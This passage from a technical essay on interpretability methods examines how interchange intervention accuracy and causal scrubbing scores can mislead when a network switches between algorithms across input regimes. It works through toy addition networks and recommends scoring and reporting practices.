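| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 1.0 |

A hypothesis that is wrong for only a tenth of the inputs can have an IIA of 0.81, which makes it seem wrong about a fifth of the time.

We can't infer from a pooled IIA score what share of inputs the model uses an algorithm on. *Circuit Condensation* (2026), which studies a form of further training that concentrates a behaviour in fewer components, gives a typical pooled score. It tested a published algorithm for completing a sentence with the correct one of two names, using 200 prompt pairs for each of three seeds. IIA for the algorithm's intermediate variable was 0.645 in the unmodified GPT-2 and 0.930 after the further training. A score of 0.645 would be consistent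 with the model using the algorithm on every input and a third of patches failing. It would also be consistent with the model using the algorithm on 80% of inputs if the selector stays, or on 64.5% if the selector moves.

The paper's control, a sham hypothesis about a different task, scored at most 0.01. This shows that not every hypothesis passes the test, but it doesn't show whether the network has different regimes. Regimes are a real possibility for this task, since *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites a 2026 finding by Franco and colleagues that the circuits for individual prompts fall into recurring families.

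Coincidences raise our two networks' scores somewhat. With their actual shares of 0.3 and 0.7, "add x and y first" scores as follows.

| Base | Source | Share of pairs | Original network, h copied | Flag network, h and flag copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x at most 3 | x at most 3 | 9% | 100% | 100% |
| x at most 3 | x above 3 | 21% | 10% | 5% |
| x above 3 | x at most 3 | 21% | 10% | 100% |
| x above 3 | x above 3 | 49% | 7.7% | 7.7% |
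| All | All | 100% | 17.0% | 34.8% |

The hypothesis is true for the same 300 inputs in both networks, yet its score is twice as high in the flag network.

### Five ways to score the same patches

Most published IIA figures score every pair against one hypothesis, as Geiger and colleagues defined the metric in 2021. *Circuit Condensation* follows this definition. The pooled score measures how well one algorithm describes the whole network. It falls as the share of inputs the algorithm is meant for falls, so it is a poor measure of how well the algorithm describes those inputs.

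A researcher can instead drop the cross-regime pairs, score each algorithm inside its own regime, and report how much of the data remains. Pîslar and colleagues do this, reporting accuracy within their groups alongside strength, the share of inputs they assign to an algorithm with internal structure. Li and colleagues also report IIA within groups. Such a score shows whether each algorithm is right where the researcher thinks it applies.

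Coverage of inputs can be misleading, though. In the addition network, the two algorithms cover all 1,000 inputs, but only 58% of pairs have both inputs in the same regime. With ten equally large regimes, only 10% would. If a researcher gave every input its own regime, coverage of inputs and accuracy within regimes would both be 100%, but the only remaining patches would copy an input's state into itself. The share of pairs kept is the sum of the squared regime shares, and it belongs next to the accuracy score.

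Another option is to keep all pairs and count a missing prediction as a failure. If we treat every cross-regime prediction of the combined causal model as undefined, the model scores 58% on the addition network. A researcher can't raise this score by splitting the inputs into smaller groups, which makes it useful for comparing hypotheses that differ in how much they predict. But 58% is the most this model could score, so the result doesn't show that its predictions fail in the other 42% of patches. Neither Pîslar and colleagues nor Li and colleagues score cross-regime pairs this way.

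If the high-level model includes the selector, no predictions are undefined. In 2021, Geiger and colleagues used such a model for a task with four handwritten digits in a grid. The top-left digit determines which of the others is the answer: 0 to 3 means the top-right digit, 4 to 6 the bottom-left, and 7 to 9 the bottom-right. The high-level model has a separate variable for each digit. Copying a 5 into the variable for the top-left digit should make the network output the base's bottom-left digit, whichever digit it would have chosen otherwise. The researchers also used these predictions to train the networks, which encouraged them to store the selector in a separate place, and a network trained in the ordinary way may not do this.

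The last option is to report A(a,b) for every combination of base and source regime. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* came close to this with its frequency bands, reporting a minimum IIA for all 20 combinations of different bands as well as the averages. A full table keeps information that the other scores combine or leave out, but ten regimes need 100 entries, each with enough patches to be reliable.

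The next table gives the single-number scores for our two networks. For high-level models that predict the result of every patch, it separates the prediction that only the partial sum moves from the prediction that the selector moves too.

| Scoring rule | Original network, h copied | Flag network, h and flag copied |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair, "add x and y first" | 17.0% | 34.8% |
| Every pair, "add y and z first" | 54.0% | 71.9% |
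| Within-regime pairs only, each with its own algorithm | 100% (on 58% of pairs) | 100% (on 58% of pairs) |
| All pairs, missing predictions count as failures | 58% | 58% |
| All pairs, only the partial sum moves | 100% | 62.2% |
| All pairs, partial sum and selector move | 62.2% | 100% |

Only the last two rows show which description fits which network. The within-regime score and the score that penalises missing predictions are the same for both, because neither depends on what happens in a cross-regime patch.

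### Why the direction matters

Li and colleagues use an interchangeability graph, which has an edge between two inputs only if patching succeeds in both directions. In the flag network, patching under "add x and y first" always succeeds from a small-x source into a large-x base, but only 5% of the reverse patches succeed. The graph therefore has edges for just 5% of these pairs, and it looks the same as if both directions usually failed.

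The effect can reverse a comparison. The flag network's IIA is twice that of the original network, but its graph is slightly sparser, with 14.8% of the possible edges compared with 16.9%. The weights that Pîslar and colleagues use avoid this problem, since a pair that succeeds in only one direction counts as half and the average weight equals the IIA, but they don't show which direction failed.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports an example of such an asymmetry, although it concerns whole circuits instead of patches. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words reached 92.1% accuracy on more common words, while circuits found with more common words reached only 71.7% on rarer ones. Reporting only the average, 81.9%, would have hidden this 20-point difference. The difference is probably because the circuits for rarer words were larger and contained most of the connections in the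 others. On a second task, subject–verb agreement, the circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger, and the accuracy difference was reversed in four of the five models.

Requiring success in both directions can also make a graph's density much lower than the IIA. If the two directions succeed independently and equally often, the density is the square of the IIA. The 24% density that Li and colleagues found for entity binding would then correspond to an IIA of √0.24, or about 49%. Without the independence assumption, the IIA could be anywhere from 24%, if both directions always succeed or fail together, to 62%, if every missing edge has exactly one failed direction.

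Their other figures suggest that independence is a reasonable assumption for this task. In the group they selected by position in the list, IIA was 90% and density was 81%, which is exactly 0.9 squared. In the group they selected with the model's internal features, IIA was 98% and density was 97%, close to the 96% that squaring gives. Both groups are well explained, so the relation may not hold for the whole graph.

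Estimating the IIA as the square root of the density fails for the original addition network. Whether "add x and y first" passes a cross-regime patch depends only on whether x equals z in the large-x input, so both directions always give the same result and the density equals the IIA. Researchers who have run the patches in both directions should report the IIA instead of leaving readers to estimate it.

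### Which patches belong in the denominator?

The 2021 definition of IIA includes self-pairs, in which base and source are the same input and the score is simply the network's ordinary accuracy. With n inputs, we can remove them from a score by computing

$$\mathrm{IIA}_{\text{different inputs}} = \frac{n \cdot \mathrm{IIA} - \text{ordinary accuracy}}{n-1}$$

For the "p and q" network from Geiger and colleagues, n is 4, the IIA is 81.25% and the ordinary accuracy is 100%, so the corrected figure is 75%. With 1,000 inputs, the correction is at most about a tenth of a percentage point. Both inputs in a self-pair belong to the same regime, so self-pairs matter most when a regime is small. If a sample contains only ten inputs from a rare regime, a tenth of the pairs within that regime are self-pairs.

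Many other patches should also leave the output unchanged, either because the source and base have the same value of the variable or because the rest of the base makes the variable irrelevant. For example, in the "p and q" network, changing p should have no effect when q is false. The table shows how the score depends on which of the 32 patches we count.

| Patches counted | Number | Successes | IIA |
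|---|---|---|---|
| All | 32 | 26 | 81.25% |
| Different inputs only | 24 | 18 | 75% |
| Different inputs, output should stay the same | 16 | 14 | 87.5% |
| Different inputs, output should change | 8 | 4 | 50% |

If patching these neurons had no effect, the IIA over all 32 patches would still be 75%, so the 81.25% is much less impressive than it seems. The eight patches that should change the output are more informative. All four that should turn "true" into "false" succeed, and all four that should turn "false" into "true" fail.

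Discarding the remaining patches would be a mistake, because they include two of the six failures. In both, the output should have stayed "true" but became "false". Such failures show that a patch has side effects. It is better to report the two kinds of patch separately, along with the score that a patch with no effect would get.

A patch that does nothing is still scored as correct when the output should stay the same, and how often that happens depends on the variable. If a variable has two equally common values, at least half of all patches should leave the output unchanged. In the addition network, where a sum has many possible values, only about 7% should. The share can also differ between cells of the regime table. If nearly all the inputs in one regime have the same answer, a patch that does nothing will score well within that regime.

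### Groups chosen after seeing the results

The choice of regimes can also inflate the score. If a researcher groups inputs because the patches between them succeeded, and then measures IIA on those same patches, their success rate will be high. Li and colleagues accepted only groups with at least 98% of the possible edges. An edge requires patches in both directions to succeed, so the IIA within each group must be at least 98%. The IIA of about 98% that they report for the groups of English-speaking and Spanish-speaking cities therefore follows from the threshold.

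To see how large a group could arise by chance, we can imagine a graph in which every possible edge is present with probability p, independently of the others. When the number of inputs n is large, the largest clique in such a graph has roughly

$$\frac{2\ln n}{\ln(1/p)}$$

members. For n = 1,000 and p = 0.24, this gives about 10. The formula is slightly too high at this size, since a direct count gives an average of about 107 cliques of eight inputs but only 0.13 cliques of nine. Within any of these cliques the IIA is 100%, even though the groups mean nothing.

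Near-cliques can be larger than full cliques. If the search accepts a density of 90%, the same random graph contains about two groups of 11 on average. A threshold of 98% makes no difference at this scale, because a group of ten has only 45 pairs and a single missing edge brings its density below 98%.

A group of several hundred inputs is thus far too large to come from independent noise. But a group can be larger than chance would produce and still not be a regime, because failed patches rarely occur at random. When we searched the addition network with only "add y and z first", 270 of the small-x inputs split into 11 cliques of 10 to 30 members, all artefacts of the wrong hypothesis. In a random graph with the same number of inputs and edges, the largest clique would have about five members.

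Testing on new inputs gives a fairer score. Repeating the patches would not help, since they would give the same outputs again. Nor is it enough to set aside some of the pairs. If input A helped to define a group through its patches with B, then a test on A and C still involves an input that the researcher selected for its success. The split has to be between inputs:

1. Divide the inputs at random into a discovery set and a test set.
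2. Use only the discovery set to learn the alignment and find the groups.
3. Turn the groups into a rule that assigns a new input to a regime without patching it.
4. Apply the rule to the test set, and only then run the patches between test inputs.

The classifiers trained by Li et al. can serve as the rule in the third step, and their scores on new inputs are more informative than the scores of the original groups. He et al. took a similar precaution when selecting components instead of inputs. They chose candidate attention heads using 1,024 prompt pairs, then measured how often patching those heads succeeded on 2,048 independently drawn pairs.

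A small task may have no further inputs to test, as with the two that Pîslar and colleagues studied, which have 1,000 and 64 possible inputs. A researcher can still use half of the inputs to find the groups, then check whether a simple rule predicts which group each remaining input belongs to. If the researcher compares many combinations of hypotheses, they should choose the best one without using the test set.

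### Sampling pairs of inputs

A language model has too many possible inputs to try every pair, so researchers sample pairs. Uniform sampling yields few pairs within small regimes. If a regime has 5% of the inputs, a sample of 1,000 pairs contains two or three pairs within it, and about 48 in each direction between it and the other inputs. If a regime has 10% of the inputs, a sample of 200 pairs, the number that *Circuit Condensation* used per seed, would contain about two pairs within it.

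It is more efficient to sample the same number of pairs for each cell of the regime table and then calculate the overall IIA with the weights w(a)w(b). With 400 pairs per cell, the standard error of each A(a,b) is at most 2.5 percentage points, as long as the pairs share few inputs. The researcher also chooses whether the weights represent how often each regime occurs in ordinary use or only in a test set that the researcher designed. Balancing the test set so that each regime has half of the inputs would change the overall score even if the network stayed the same.

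Pairs that share inputs contain less information than the same number of independent pairs. Patching between all 512 prompts in the entity-binding graph takes 261,632 patches, and a single unusual prompt can affect the 1,022 that include it. To estimate the uncertainty, a researcher should resample inputs along with all their pairs, instead of treating each pair as a separate observation.

Using a pass mark makes sampling harder when the true accuracy is close to it. He et al. proved that the number of patches needed to show that a set of components exceeds a given success rate grows with the inverse square of the distance between that rate and the true one. Their tests of 66 such claims in language models agreed with this. If the pass mark is 90%, showing that a regime passes takes about nine times as many patches when its true accuracy is 91% as when it is 93%. Reporting the accuracy with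 its uncertainty is often more useful than reporting that a regime passed.

### How causal scrubbing chooses what to swap

IIA mostly uses pairs in which the variable takes a new value, and checks for a particular new output. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a test that makes only swaps that should not matter if the hypothesis is true.

1. Choose a random reference input and start from the network's output.
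2. For each part of the network that is important under the hypothesis, choose a random input that has the same value of the corresponding variable as the reference input.
3. Work backwards in the same way through the parts that feed into it, choosing new inputs each time.
4. For parts that are unimportant under the hypothesis, take the states from a completely random input, using the same one for all the unimportant parts that feed into a given component.
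5. Run the network with all these replacements, repeat this many times, and compare its average performance with that of the unaltered network.

We can apply the rule for important parts to h in the original addition network and leave the rest of the run alone. The hypothesis is "add x and y first", and the reference input is (2, 4, 5), which gives 11. Any of the 50 inputs with x + y = 6 may then supply h. In 30 of them, x is at most 3, so h is 6 and the output stays at 11. In the other 20, h is y + z, which equals 6 in two cases. The output changes in the remaining 18. Causal scrubbing can thus detect that the hypothesis is wrong for some inputs if it draws sources from both regimes.

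The regime can enter the choice of inputs in different ways, each of which tests a different claim.

| The source must match the reference input in | Possible sources for (2, 4, 5) | Original network, h copied | Flag network, h and flag copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| x + y | 50 | 32 keep the output | 32 keep the output |
| x + y and the regime | 30 | 30 keep the output | 30 keep the output |
| The partial sum that its own algorithm uses | 65 | 65 keep the output | 30 keep the output |

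If the source must come from the same regime, both networks pass, and the test can't show whether the selector is transferred along with the sum. If the source only has to match in the partial sum, 35 of the 65 possible sources have x above 3. Patching from any of these leaves the original network's output at 11, but in the flag network it also copies the other regime's flag, which changes the output to 6 + 2 = 8. If the hypothesis had a separate place for the flag, the researcher would choose two inputs independently, one that matches in the partial sum to supply h and one that matches in the regime to supply the flag.

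A stricter matching rule makes the test easier to pass because it permits fewer swaps. Redwood Research found that permitting more swaps lowered the score of a hypothesis about a small network that checks whether parentheses balance. Two partly detailed hypotheses recovered 88% and 84% of the network's performance, but combining their details permitted more swaps and lowered the figure to 72%. Requiring the source to come from the same regime as the reference input removes swaps. If the source must match in every detail, the only possible source is the reference input itself, and any hypothesis passes. This can happen unintentionally in a small data set, because a rare regime may contain no other input with the same partial sum.

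Averaging performance over inputs can also make a false hypothesis look correct, as *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* illustrates with a faulty adding network. The network adds up a list whose last number is either −1 or 1, but its answer is always 2 too high. A false hypothesis treats the last number as unimportant, so causal scrubbing replaces it at random. The error then falls to 0 in a quarter of cases, rises to 4 in another quarter, and stays at 2 in the rest. The average error is still 2, so the false hypothesis appears perfect. The post recommends looking at individual examples. With several regimes, averaging within each cell of the regime table also helps, since a swap could improve the results in one regime and damage them in another.

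### An example report

The flag network is a good example because its cross-regime results depend on the direction. The first table below shows how we ran the test and what else a report on a trained network would need.

| Item | Flag network | For a trained network, also report |
|---|---|---|
| Regimes | x at most 3 (300 inputs) and x above 3 (700 inputs), fixed before patching | The rule that assigns inputs, how the researcher found it, and its accuracy on new inputs |
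| Evidence for two regimes | Each algorithm succeeds on 100% of pairs in its own regime and on less than 9% in the other | A different kind of test, such as selective ablation |
| Places copied | h and the flag, together | The layer, position and subspace, and the data used to learn them |
| Prediction made in advance | The partial sum and the selector both move | Predictions for the main rival hypotheses |
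| Pairs | All 999,000 ordered pairs of different inputs | The number of held-out inputs, the number of pairs per cell, and the uncertainty |
| Patches that should change the output | 93.5% | IIA on these patches alone |
| Score of a patch that does nothing | 6.5% | The same figure for each cell |
| Patched states that no input produces | 29% within regimes, 100% between them | A measure of distance from natural states |
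| Smaller patches | Copying h alone and the flag alone each match the selector model on every pair | Controls at the same place with other subspaces |

The second table gives the IIA for each combination of regimes, without self-pairs.

| Base | Source | Pairs | Sum and selector move | Only the sum moves | "Add x and y first" | "Add y and z first" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x at most 3 | x at most 3 | 89,700 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 8.8% |
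| x at most 3 | x above 3 | 210,000 | 100% | 10% | 5% | 100% |
| x above 3 | x at most 3 | 210,000 | 100% | 10% | 100% | 5% |
| x above 3 | x above 3 | 489,300 | 100% | 100% | 7.6% | 100% |
| All | All | 999,000 | 100% | 62.2% | 34.8% | 71.8% |

In the two cross-regime rows, the algorithm for the source's regime scores 100%, and the algorithm that the base normally uses scores 5%. The 71.8% in the bottom row is close to the true share of inputs on which the network adds y and z first, which is 70%, but only because the selector moves. The corresponding score in the original network, which has the same regimes, is 54.0%, so the bottom row alone is not reliable evidence of that share.
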